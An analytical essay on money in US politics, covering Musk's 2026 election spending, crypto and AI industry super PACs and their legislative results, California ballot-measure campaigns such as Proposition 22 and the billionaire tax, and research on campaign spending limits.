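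Republican party committees and allied super PACs raised $2.1 billion, against $1.4 billion for the Democratic ones, but Democratic candidates in competitive Senate races outspent their opponents, according to Bloomberg News. Logan Phillips, who runs an election forecasting site, told Fortune that his model treats outside spending as a poor predictor of results and individual donations to candidates as a good one. This agrees with Brown's findings on governors. The correlation doesn't show that small donations cause wins, because people give to candidates they already like.

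When a donor's candidate wins, that doesn't show that the donor's money caused the win. Michael Bloomberg gave between $58 million and $116 million, depending on the estimate, to help Democrats in 2026, and the party took both chambers. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, gave $16.5 million to support Talarico, who won easily. Both men backed the party that the national swing favoured. Ken Griffin, a hedge fund manager, gave $15 million to help the Republican Byron Donalds become governor of Florida, but Florida has not elected a Democratic governor since 1994. Industry super PACs also backed some candidates who were likely to win anyway, so it is hard to tell how much their money mattered.

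A donor's money is most likely to decide a close race, and a donor who could identify close races in advance would do much better than Musk did. Paxton's race was not close. Polls can miss a swing of this size until late in a campaign, when most of the money is committed and few voters are undecided.

The election losses may cost Musk more than his donations did. Texas has given his companies more than $1.6 billion in tax incentives, and the new governor, Gina Hinojosa, campaigned against generous subsidies, according to Scripps News (2026). Tesla shares fell 3.3 per cent and SpaceX shares 3.8 per cent the day after the election, while the wider market rose. For a company worth $1 trillion, a fall of 3.3 per cent is $33 billion. Investors were reacting to a change of control in Washington as well as in Texas, so only part of the fall reflects the loss of particular allies, but its size gives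 an idea of how much Musk had at stake compared with what he spent.

He can afford to try again. Scripps News estimated his fortune at $875 billion, so $474 million is about 0.05 per cent of it, roughly what $200 is to someone with $400,000. Spending 1 per cent of it in the next cycle would come to $8.75 billion, nearly three-quarters of the $11.87 billion that all federal races cost in 2026, according to an AdImpact count reported by CBS News. The evidence from advertising suggests that most of that money would win very few votes, because a close state has a limited number of television slots and undecided voters.

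A fortune of that size can buy influence that does not appear in election filings. In 2022 Musk and his co-investors paid $44 billion for Twitter, now X, about 90 times what he gave in the 2026 cycle. He says he bought it to protect free speech, and the purchase included an advertising business. But he also used the platform to campaign for Trump in 2024 and against Talarico in 2026, and nobody has a good estimate of how many votes that changed.

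## Can one industry buy its own statute? Crypto and AI

Musk spent most of his 2026 political money trying to save a party's majority. The cryptocurrency industry has wanted something narrower, a federal law that sets rules its companies like, and it has backed candidates of both parties to get it. AI investors and executives then copied this approach.

### Fairshake in 2024

Crypto had support in both parties until the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Many Democrats then began to worry about consumers, while Republicans objected to Gary Gensler's tough approach as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Fortune (2024) reported. The industry responded with Fairshake, a super PAC with one affiliate for Republicans and another for Democrats. Most of its money came from the exchange Coinbase, the payments company Ripple, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm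 that invests in crypto. Andreessen Horowitz had given $47 million by the end of May 2024, according to Fortune (2024).

Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. It spent about $10 million against her before the March 2024 primary, mostly on attack adverts that did not mention cryptocurrency. After she lost and blamed billionaires, Fairshake's spokesman, Josh Vlasto, publicly thanked her for giving the group credit, according to a Public Citizen report reposted on the forum PMBug. That credit was doubtful, because the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC gave $5 million to a super PAC supporting the winner, Adam Schiff, according to Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?*

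The adverts for candidates Fairshake supported avoided crypto too. In Nevada, Fairshake spent nearly $2 million supporting Steven Horsford, a Democratic congressman who had voted for crypto bills, and Newsio (2024) describes the commercials as being about union jobs and the price of insulin. This makes sense if the adverts were meant to win over voters with issues they care about, while politicians would notice who paid for them.

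The industry spent the most in Ohio, where it put $40 million into helping the Republican Bernie Moreno beat Sherrod Brown, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Moreno won by 50.2 per cent to 46.4, or about 210,000 votes, according to CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026). Crypto money would explain his lead if every $380 of it persuaded one Brown voter to switch. That is nearly four times Chen and Kalla's average cost. But Musk's results in Texas suggest that persuasion costs far more than the average in a race already full of advertising, and Ohio's had drawn more than any earlier Senate contest. Trump also carried the state by 11 points. The money may have decided the seat, but Moreno could easily have won without it.

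Three days after the election, the industry had not lost any of the 48 races called, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Crypto’s $135 Million Campaign Is Undefeated in 48 Races So Far* (2024). Safe seats account for much of that record. Molly White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that of the 39 candidates endorsed by Stand With Crypto, an advocacy group that Coinbase started, 32 were incumbents and 27 had at least a 90 per cent chance of winning. White, who runs a tracker of crypto and AI money, thinks the PACs give small sums to near-certain winners partly to gain their loyalty and partly to improve the win rate.

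### What followed in law

In July 2025 Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the first comprehensive federal law on stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. The industry wanted a second bill more, the Clarity Act, which would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the much smaller Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and give the CFTC most of it. Critics saw this as a way to avoid close supervision. The House passed a version in July 2025 by 294 votes to 134.

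The bill failed in the Senate on 15 September 2026, with 49 of the 60 votes it needed to proceed and 50 against. Four Republicans and every Democrat who voted opposed it. According to WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026), many Democrats thought its ethics clause was too weak to stop a president profiting from crypto, and their concern grew after Trump disclosed that he and his family had earned $1.4 billion from crypto ventures in a year. Banks also opposed the bill because it would have let crypto firms compete for deposits by paying rewards on stablecoins.

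The industry gained a lot without a second statute. The SEC policed crypto aggressively under Biden but largely stopped under Paul Atkins, a former adviser to the industry whom Trump chose to run the agency. Since the Senate vote, both agencies have been writing rules and granting exemptions. Moreno thinks they can achieve 80 per cent of what the bill would have done, according to The Block's *Hill, Moreno blame delays for missed Clarity Act window* (2026). French Hill, the Republican who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, is less hopeful, because agency rules can be challenged in court and a later administration can try to undo them.

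Moreno said the bill had no chance in the last weeks of the old Congress. Horsford and another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, want to negotiate a new version in 2027 with stronger ethics rules, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats See Path to Reviving CLARITY Act in 2027* (2026). The investment bank TD Cowen thinks progress in the next two years is unlikely.

### Would it have happened anyway?

Trump's support for crypto explains a lot of this, particularly the change at the SEC, which needed no new law. The industry may have partly bought that support. Fortune (2025) puts its spending on the 2024 elections at over $200 million, including support for Trump, and LPE Project argues that he badly needed the money because he was struggling to post bonds in civil lawsuits. But his family earns so much from crypto that he has a reason to favour it whoever paid for his campaign.

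The industry had also been lobbying for years. Its first major trade group in Washington, the Blockchain Association, dates from 2018, and Coinbase and Ripple employed more registered lobbyists in 2024 than ever before. Stand With Crypto organised ordinary users, and by June 2024 its members had emailed or called Congress more than 200,000 times, according to Fortune (2024). Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, told constituents that she had voted for an earlier market-structure bill after hearing from 103 of them.

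Congress was moving towards the industry before any of Fairshake's candidates took office. In May 2024 the Senate voted to overturn an SEC accounting rule that discouraged banks from holding crypto for customers. Eleven members of the Democratic caucus voted yes, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, according to the critic Stephen Diehl in *Every Democrat Who Enabled Trump's Crypto Corruption*. Biden vetoed the measure. New members cannot explain the vote, which came six months before the general election, but fear of Fairshake might, since Porter had been defeated two months earlier.

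The GENIUS Act votes do little to separate these causes. Ferguson et al. found that each extra $1,000 from crypto interests was associated with 0.2 per cent higher odds of a yes vote. On that estimate, $100,000 would raise a legislator's chance of voting yes from 50 per cent to about 55. But Bill Hagerty, the senator who introduced the bill, received $98,000 from crypto executives in 2023–24 and would have voted for it anyway. Members from richer districts and more conservative Democrats were also more likely to vote yes, which suggests that some of the money went to people who already agreed.

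### Ohio again

Fairshake began 2026 with a large reserve. In May it still had $165 million and had not announced its targets, which infuriated Republicans who had promoted its bills, according to Axios' *GOP to crypto* (2026). Holding back makes sense under Chamon and Kaplan's theory, because unspent money can threaten many legislators at once.

In September, shortly after the Clarity Act failed, Fairshake committed $30 million against Brown, who was running for Ohio's other Senate seat. Crypto groups eventually spent more than $64 million on the race. With nearly all votes counted, Brown beat the Republican Jon Husted by 49.7 to 45.5 per cent. He could now help oversee the industry again.

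Fairshake spent $166 million in all. Other counts of $170 million and $176 million include crypto PACs outside its network. Camila Grigera Naón (2026), in *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms*, reports that the network spent roughly $75 million supporting Republicans, $30 million supporting Democrats and $36 million opposing Democrats. Juliana Stratton won a Senate seat in Illinois even though the network spent about $10 million against her in the primary. Bryan Steil, who chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, lost despite nearly $2 million of crypto support. Andy Barr won a Senate seat in Kentucky after crypto PACs spent almost $8 million on his primary.

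By the morning after the 2026 election, news organisations had called 12 competitive races in which crypto or AI super PACs spent money. White counts nine defeats for the side the PACs backed. The PACs spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those 12 races and $28.3 million on the winning side. Ohio accounts for about $64 million of the losing total, so in the other races they spent more on winners. The losses also came in a Democratic landslide, just as the PACs' perfect record in 2024 came in a good Republican year.

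Stand With Crypto still counts 226 friendly members in the new House, a majority, although it has an obvious interest in a high number.

### The AI networks

Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, is a deliberate copy of Fairshake. Vlasto helped found it, and it too has an arm for each party, along with a non-profit that does not name its donors. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. These donors want light regulation and a single federal rulebook that overrides state AI laws.

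Public First started a few months later to oppose it, and wants stricter safeguards. Its non-profit arm received $20 million from Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to one of Public First's super PACs. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Matt Sledge's 2026 analysis for The Intercept, reports that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using the company's money on elections. The same non-profit sent nearly $10 million to a Democratic super PAC between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Such a restriction has a limited effect, because a gift that pays for a group's other work leaves more of its remaining money free for campaigns.

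NDTV Profit, carrying a Bloomberg report, gives these results, with two of Leading the Future's races still uncalled:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Candidates elected | 41 | 10 |
| Spending per candidate backed | About $1.1 million | About $3.7 million |

Leading the Future has a higher win rate mostly because of the races it chose. It backed many candidates in safe seats, including some with hardly any record on AI.

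Its best-known fight was in the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had written New York's RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who won 39 per cent of the vote and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg.

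Neither network gained much from this. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, and he told both AI companies on election night that he would not take his cues from them. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that favours regulation, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits until the attacks made him famous. The attacks also cost Leading the Future a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman withdrew after OpenAI employees objected.

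The network spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican senator who lost in heavily Republican South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. Reported totals range from $4.1 million to $5.2 million, depending on the date of the count and whether it includes Building the Future, a committee the network added in October to support candidates friendly to data centres.

### Reconciling the counts

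Leading the Future said it had $140 million in commitments, and that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Its federal filing for that period showed $50.3 million, according to NOTUS (2026). The larger totals cover the whole network, including the non-profit, so outsiders cannot check them.

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, the network's page on White's tracker, lists $37.3 million of independent expenditures in 50 races. That agrees with press figures of $27.4 million in primaries and about $10 million in the general election. The $54 million in the table therefore includes other spending. Part of the difference is probably the $2 million or more that the network spent on Florida's race for governor, which federal records leave out, and the rest may be overhead and issue advertising. The $63 million for Public First is the group's own figure. The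 tracker's total for all AI super PACs, $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, is the better measure of money spent directly on congressional elections.

Sledge's analysis, published on 29 October, found that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. By then the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, and Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election. Five per cent of that total is about $3 million, less than the super PACs spent on Graham's race alone. Either the share rose in the final days or South Carolina was rated safe and so not counted as contested. Favouring primaries makes sense in any case, given Kalla and Broockman's findings on where campaigns persuade people.

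### What AI money has obtained in law

Winning candidates did not always vote or talk as their sponsors hoped. Byron Donalds endorsed state AI regulation after Leading the Future had backed him for governor of Florida. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's top beneficiaries, advocates federal guardrails.

Clients paid $130 million for AI-related lobbying in 2025, more than all AI super PACs spent on congressional seats in two years. Most of that money came from clients other than the best-known AI developers. In 2024, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying and Anthropic reported $720,000, a small fraction of what large technology companies spend.

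The AI industry has so far failed to achieve its main federal goal, overriding state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's tax and spending bill, and a second attempt failed later that year. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. As with crypto, the industry got more from the president than from Congress, and the next president could reverse those gains.

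Companies that wanted state rules did better, though they also lost some fights. In 2024 Anthropic cautiously supported an amended version of SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower bill that Anthropic endorsed. In Utah, the White House pressed a Republican legislator, Doug Fiefia, to drop a bill on AI transparency. Fiefia then campaigned against AI super PACs and won his primary for the state Senate.

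Congress's inaction partly helps both networks. It prevents the strict federal rules that Leading the Future opposes, but it also leaves state laws in force. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate. A law overriding state laws would also need 60 votes.

### Is fear the mechanism?

Seats alone cannot explain what Fairshake achieved, because 40 or 50 friendly members, most of whom would have won anyway, are far from a majority. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg 2026), Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, said that AI super PACs spend partly to send a signal to other politicians. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said in 2024 that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career.

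The May 2024 vote on the SEC's accounting rule gives this some support. Of the five Democratic senators in close races that year, who had the most to fear from a super PAC, three (Bob Casey, Jacky Rosen and Jon Tester) voted with the industry, compared with eight of the other 46 members of the caucus. But five is a tiny sample, and senators from closely divided states also tend to be more moderate. Brown is a clearer case. After losing in 2024, he ran in 2026 promising to keep an open mind about crypto, as Kate Ackley reported. But he still pledged to take on the "crypto/data center crowd".

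The Clarity Act is the strongest evidence on the other side. No Democrat voted for it, although the vote took place seven weeks before an election and Fairshake still had tens of millions of dollars to spend. If the threat of that spending were enough, some Democrats should have voted yes. Trump's earnings had made the bill a story about corruption, and the banks were an organised opponent with money of their own. The stablecoin law passed more easily, which fits Culpepper's view that business wins when the public is not watching. Fear of campaign spending probably influences legislators on issues their voters ignore, but much less once voters care. Voters are starting to care about AI, so Leading the Future may have copied Fairshake's method too late.

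A better test would compare state legislators who plan to run for Congress with those who don't, because the second group is mostly not exposed to federal super PACs. If the attack on Bores frightened people, the first group should have sponsored fewer AI bills since 2025, and the second about as many as before. A researcher could check this from public records, although these would miss bills that nobody dared to draft.

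The next crypto bill will be another test. In 2025, 78 House Democrats voted for the Clarity Act. If many of them did so out of fear, Brown's victory should make them less willing to support a similar bill in 2027. Horsford and Gottheimer have not changed their minds, but Fairshake has spent to help both and never had reason to threaten them.

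## Can money write law directly through ballot measures?

Crypto and AI companies had to get their bills through Congress, where 41 senators can block most bills. In states that let citizens petition for a popular vote, a company can write its own law and ask voters to pass it.

In California, the sponsor files the measure's text with the attorney general, who writes the title and summary that voters will see. The sponsor then has 180 days to collect signatures from registered voters. In 2026, an ordinary statute needed 546,651 signatures and a constitutional amendment needed 874,641. Collecting them typically costs millions of dollars, according to SFist's *East Bay Man Scraps Ballot Measures Due to Pressure from OpenAI* (2026). The measure then needs a simple majority of votes to pass. Committee chairs can't delay it and the governor can't veto it.

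A law passed by ballot measure can also last longer than an ordinary law. According to Ballotpedia, California legislators cannot change a statute that voters passed without voters' approval, unless the measure itself allows it. Ballot measures are also the most direct way to turn money into law, because a sponsor can pay for the signatures and then has to win only one election.

### Proposition 22

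Uber, Lyft and DoorDash sponsored Proposition 22 in 2020 to escape a California law passed the year before. That law, AB 5, treated a worker as an employee unless the company could show, among other things, that the work fell outside its usual business. Uber would have struggled to show this about driving passengers, so it faced paying for overtime and unemployment insurance. The companies pledged $90 million for a ballot campaign while still asking the legislature for an exemption, which they didn't get. In August 2020 a judge ordered Uber and Lyft to reclassify their drivers as employees.

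The measure, which the companies drafted, made the drivers independent contractors and gave them some benefits in return. One was guaranteed pay of 120 per cent of the minimum wage for time spent on a trip or delivery, but not for time spent waiting for one. The campaign could also advertise these benefits.

Supporters and opponents together raised $224.6 million, according to Ballotpedia's *Contributions to California ballot proposition campaigns*. The companies gave about $200 million of this, and the other side raised roughly $20 million, mostly from unions. Voters passed the measure with 58.6 per cent, or nearly 10 million votes, so the companies spent about $20 per supporter. Uber's shares rose about 14 per cent the next day, while the Nasdaq index rose about 4 per cent. Uber was then worth about $63 billion, so the difference comes to some $6 billion, or 30 times what all the companies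 spent together. Some of the rise may have been a reaction to the national election.

The text lets the legislature amend the law only by a seven-eighths vote of each house, and only in ways that further the law's purpose. California's Assembly has 80 members and its Senate 40, so 11 Assembly members or six senators can block an amendment. Overriding the governor's veto requires only a two-thirds vote of each house.

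Drivers and a union challenged the measure in court, and a county judge struck it down in August 2021, partly because it limited the legislature's constitutional power over workers' compensation. An appeals court reversed most of that ruling in March 2023 but removed a clause that applied the seven-eighths rule to laws on drivers' collective bargaining. The state Supreme Court unanimously upheld the measure in July 2024. The companies operated under it throughout the litigation and lost only that clause. Its removal made it easier for the legislature to give ride-hailing drivers the right to unionise in 2025, in a deal that also reduced the insurance Uber and Lyft must carry.

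The same companies failed in Massachusetts. In 2022 the state's highest court kept a similar measure off the ballot because it combined unrelated subjects. Two years later Uber and Lyft settled a state lawsuit by paying $175 million and accepting a pay floor of $32.50 an hour for time on trips.

### Is money better at defeating measures?

For a long time, researchers thought that money could defeat ballot measures but not pass them. In *The Populist Paradox* (1999), the political scientist Elisabeth Gerber compared campaigns in eight states by who had paid for them. Economic groups, such as companies and trade associations, were fairly good at defeating measures they opposed but rarely passed their own. Citizen groups, which have more volunteers and less money, were better at passing laws. Gerber argues that advertising can create enough doubt for voters to keep the law as it is, while a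 new law needs a majority that wants it.

But sponsors, like candidates, may spend most when they are losing, which makes their money look less effective than it is. Thomas Stratmann (2006) dealt with this by comparing parts of California that saw different amounts of television advertising about the same measure. He found that advertising in favour had a significant effect, at least as large as that of advertising against. John de Figueiredo, Chang Ho Ji and Thad Kousser (2011) used instrumental variables for spending on California measures from 1976 to 2004, and checked the results against early polls. They also found that spending on either side had strong effects, and concluded that the older result arose because sponsors spend more on measures that are likely to fail.

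In 2008 a political committee in Oregon mailed voters a guide to that year's ballot measures, and Todd Rogers and Joel Middleton (2015) randomly chose which precincts received it. The guide increased votes for the measures it recommended and votes against those it opposed. Rogers and Middleton estimate that two initiatives would have passed without it.

These findings are compatible with Gerber's. A dollar may change as many votes for a measure as against it, while companies still lose most of the measures they propose because few people want them. Pacific Gas and Electric, a California utility, spent about $46 million in 2010 on a measure that would have made it harder for cities to set up public power companies. The measure's opponents spent almost nothing, and it lost with 47.5 per cent of the vote.

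Recent California measures show that spending totals predict results only loosely. The 2022 figures below come from Ballotpedia, and the 2026 figures, which run to 22 October, come from the California Secretary of State (2026).

| Measure | Raised for | Raised against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 29 (2022), rules for dialysis clinics | $8.0 million | $74.6 million | Rejected |
| 30 (2022), tax on incomes above $2 million | $48.1 million | $31.9 million | Rejected |
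| 31 (2022), whether to keep a ban on flavoured tobacco | $48.1 million | $23.3 million | Kept |
| 41 (2026), limits on new state taxes | $58.4 million | $22.7 million | Rejected |
| 42 (2026), ban on new taxes on personal property | $128.0 million | $22.7 million | Passed |

The larger spender won three of the five votes. The tobacco companies lost on Proposition 31, but their petition alone delayed the ban by almost two years. A new California law goes on hold until the vote if opponents collect enough signatures for a referendum.

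### The billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5 per cent tax on the wealth of about 200 Californians worth more than $1 billion. SEIU-UHW, a health workers' union, proposed it to replace federal money for healthcare and expected it to raise $100 billion. It reached the ballot in November 2026, along with Propositions 41 and 42, which its opponents had sponsored to cancel it.

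Each rival measure was what campaigners call a poison pill. If Proposition 42 and the tax had both passed, and Proposition 42 had received more votes, the tax would have been void. The opponents could therefore win even if a majority supported the tax. The rival petitions also forced the union to spend most of its available money on signatures, which left little to answer advertisements later, according to *California voters pass ban on wealth taxes*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times.

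About 80 donors gave more than $333 million to Building a Better California, the main committee opposing California's wealth tax, according to Ynetnews' *The 'Avengers' won*. Google co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million. Including money from outside the committee, billionaires spent $378 million, according to Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California's wealth tax. It worked*. The tax's supporters had raised $33.4 million by 22 October, according to HeadTopics' *California billionaires tax fails*.

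Voters were rejecting the tax by 52.8 per cent to 47.2 when the Associated Press called the result. Paviour reports in *Proposition 42 passes, creating new obstacle to future California wealth taxes* that voters also rejected Proposition 41, which the committee had stopped funding in September. Proposition 42 passed with just over 51 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026).

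The billionaires who opposed the tax had influential allies. Governor Gavin Newsom opposed it, and so did the California Teachers Association and Planned Parenthood, which usually side with unions. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's labour federation, told the Associated Press that this made the measure harder to pass than if only billionaires had opposed it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. Some billionaires also used a form of structural power by leaving the state. Brin moved to Nevada before the date that would have decided who owed the tax. A Stanford study reported by CBS News found that people who had already left took about 30 per cent of California's billionaire wealth with them, and that the tax might raise only $30 billion.

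Still, the money could easily have decided the result. If 12 million people voted on Proposition 40, about 340,000 of them would have had to switch sides for it to pass. The $378 million comes to about $1,100 for each of those voters, ten times Chen and Kalla's estimate of the cost of persuading someone. So the money could have been decisive even if it was a tenth as effective as they estimate. The same electorate kept a higher income tax on people earning more than $371,000, so Californians were not hostile to taxing the rich in general.

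The campaign was a good bet for the donors. Even if the tax would have raised only $30 billion, they broke even as a group if their campaign made the tax 1.3 percentage points less likely to pass. But each donor had a reason to let the others pay. According to Ynetnews, about two dozen donors or their representatives held a call every Tuesday for months, partly to press one another for more money. Olson's theory predicts that very small groups, such as the 200 billionaires, can get their members to contribute.

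The billionaires who put $159 million into Proposition 42 mostly stayed out of the advertising. Firefighters and building workers promoted the measure as a way to protect pensions, according to *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections* (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026). There is evidence that hiding the sponsor affects how people vote. In 1988 voters narrowly passed Proposition 103, which cut insurance rates, although insurers had spent more than $60 million opposing it and promoting their own measures. The political scientist Arthur Lupia interviewed voters as they left the polls and found that those who knew little about the five insurance measures on the ballot, but knew what the insurers wanted, voted much like those who knew the details.

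Proposition 42 is an exception to Gerber's pattern, since an economic group wrote a law and voters passed it. But it bans something California had never done, so voters who supported it kept their taxes as they were. It changed more for legislators than for the union, because the legislature can no longer pass a wealth tax by an ordinary vote. The union plans to try again in 2028 and would need a constitutional amendment that cancels Proposition 42. Since Proposition 40 was also an amendment, the union would need the same number of signatures and the same simple majority as before.

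Money is probably more effective at blocking measures than at passing them. Opponents only need voters to leave the law alone, they can sponsor rival measures, and in a referendum they gain time even when they lose. Their advantage comes from these options, not from "no" advertisements working better. A sponsor needs a proposal that a majority can accept, which for Uber meant adding benefits for drivers.

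### Bargaining with a measure

A sponsor can also use a ballot measure to get a bill passed. In California, proponents may withdraw an initiative until 131 days before the election, which in 2026 was 25 June. Suppose a company has qualified a measure that is worth $500 million to it and has a 40 per cent chance of passing after an $80 million campaign. Going ahead is worth $120 million to the company on average, so it should withdraw the measure in exchange for any bill worth more than that. Opponents who would lose $500 million if the measure passed, and would also spend $80 million on the campaign, should accept any bill that costs them less than $280 million. A bill between those two amounts leaves both sides better off because neither has to pay for a campaign.

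In 2026 Uber qualified an initiative to cap lawyers' fees and limit what crash victims could recover for medical costs. Trial lawyers responded with an initiative that would have made the company more liable for sexual misconduct. Uber had set aside $78 million and the lawyers had raised about $77 million, according to KPBS's *California leaders yet to reach deal* (2026). Both sides agreed to withdraw their initiatives in return for a bill that limits medical claims after crashes in ride-hailing vehicles and requires stricter checks on drivers, and Uber gave up its proposed cap on fees.

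Threatening a ballot measure can be much cheaper than campaigning for one. In 2018 soft drink companies put about $7 million into an initiative that would have made it harder for California's cities to raise any tax. They withdrew it when the legislature banned new local taxes on soft drinks until 2031. Cities had opposed the initiative, and many legislators voted for the ban even though they said they disliked it.

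The only AI measure with substantial backing from an AI company also ended in a bill. In late 2025 Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, proposed an initiative to restrict the chatbots that children can use. OpenAI then filed a rival measure that largely repeated existing law, and under both texts the measure with more votes would prevail, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026). In January 2026 the two merged their proposals, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million, as The News International's *OpenAI, Common Sense Media back AI safety ballot* reports. The joint text dropped a ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. It also dropped private citizens' right to sue, according to Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026).

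Other child safety groups objected that the measure would narrow companies' liability and that the legislature could change it later only by a two-thirds vote (LAist, *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*). It never reached the ballot. By late March, Common Sense Media was supporting a bill instead, and Newsom signed it in September as Adam's Law, named after a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT. OpenAI helped negotiate the terms, but so did Google, Meta and Amazon, which had not sponsored the initiative (Forlini, 2026, *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift*). Anthropic obtained an exemption because it does not allow users under 18. OpenAI's rival measure probably helped it weaken Common Sense Media's initiative, but there is little sign that it got better terms in the final law than companies that only lobbied.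 The law is also easier to amend than the initiative would have been, because it is an ordinary statute.

The threat of a ballot measure is empty without money to gather signatures. Alexander Oldham, a Californian with no political experience, filed two initiatives, drafted with the help of chatbots, to create state watchdogs for AI companies. OpenAI asked the state's campaign finance regulator to investigate his connections to the industry, since his stepsister works at Anthropic. He withdrew both initiatives in February 2026 and blamed intimidation, mainly by OpenAI. SFist reports that he had never intended a serious campaign, and he had no obvious way to pay for hundreds of thousands of signatures.

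Sponsors who can pay for a measure still fail to get a deal if their opponents expect to win the vote. In June, SEIU-UHW offered to cut its proposed billionaire tax from 5 to 2 per cent, and Newsom refused. A deal can also turn out worse for sponsors than the vote it replaced. The sponsors of an initiative on local taxes withdrew it in June, and the legislature put a milder version on the ballot as Proposition 43, according to Burke, Williams & Sorensen, a law firm. Voters rejected it, so the sponsors got nothing.

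## Do legal limits hold, and can money change them?

The billionaires who fought California's wealth tax could spend $378 million because no law capped their gifts to a ballot campaign. Many countries cap what candidates may spend or accept, and 23 American states banned corporate election spending until 2010. If such limits reduce how much political power money can buy, wealthy people have a reason to get rid of them, and some in the United States have paid for lawsuits that overturned them.

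### What limits change

Britain has capped candidates' spending in each constituency since 1883. The cap depends on the number of voters and on whether the constituency is urban or rural, and Parliament has changed the formula several times for some constituencies and not others. In *How Do Campaign Spending Limits Affect Elections?*, Fouirnaies (2021) used these changes to isolate the effect of the cap, with spending records for more than 70,000 candidates from 1885 to 2019. Where the cap rose, campaigns spent more, mostly on advertising, and Labour candidates did worse. Fewer people stood, elections became less competitive, and incumbents increased their advantage in money and votes.

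A spending cap removes only the biggest spender's last pounds, which should be the least effective, so its direct effect on votes could be small. The change in the number of candidates suggests that caps work partly by encouraging people to run against an incumbent who can't vastly outspend them. But British caps now restrain few campaigns. Candidates spent an average of 75 per cent of the legal maximum between 1885 and 1911 but only about a third in recent elections, according to a column published by CEPR, a network of economists.

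In 2015 Brazil introduced spending caps for mayoral campaigns, based on the most any candidate in the same town had spent in 2012. Where that figure was R$142,857 or less, the cap was R$100,000. Elsewhere it was 70 per cent of the 2012 figure, which is also R$100,000 at the threshold. But officials adjusted the two rules for inflation over different periods, so in the 2016 election a town just below the threshold had a cap of about R$108,000 and a town just above it had one of about R$134,000. Since the towns were otherwise similar, differences in their elections should come from the cap.

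Avis, Ferraz and colleagues (2022), in *Money and Politics*, found that a stricter cap on campaign spending attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy and relied less on their own money. It also made mayors less likely to win re-election, but did not improve education or health services in the short run.

A study of Colombia comes closest to measuring what donors get. There the cap on gifts to candidates for mayor jumps when the number of registered voters passes certain thresholds. Saad Gulzar, Miguel Rueda and Nelson Ruiz (2022) compared towns on either side of these thresholds and found that looser caps led mayors to award more public contracts, worth more money, to their own donors. Those contracts were also more likely to run late and over budget. They found little sign that looser caps changed who ran or how close the race was, and they think larger gifts concentrated influence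 among a few top donors. So a contribution limit seems to reduce the influence donors get for their money, at least where a single official can hand out contracts.

Thomas Stratmann and Francisco Aparicio-Castillo (2006) found that winners' margins were narrower in US states that limited contributions. The limits had less effect on incumbents who had been in office when they were passed. Those legislators may have written limits that suited them, or they may already have been too well known for a challenger to catch up.

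### Seats moved and taxes did not

Citizens United struck down bans on corporate election spending in 23 states and changed little in the other 27, so researchers can compare how the two groups changed after the 2010 ruling. Tilman Klumpp, Hugo Mialon and Michael Williams (2016) did this for state house elections. They estimated that the ruling raised a Republican candidate's chance of winning by about 4 percentage points on average, and by 10 or more in several states.

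That is a large effect for a change in spending rules, and the comparison may overstate it. The states that had bans include West Virginia, Kentucky, Tennessee and the Dakotas, where rural white voters were leaving the Democratic Party for other reasons. If Republicans would have gained more in those states anyway, the estimate would include gains that Citizens United did not cause.

Cailin Slattery, Alisa Tazhitdinova and Sarah Robinson (2023) used the same comparison to study state taxes. Ten years after the ruling, they found no meaningful effect on tax rates, tax revenue or tax breaks for individual companies.

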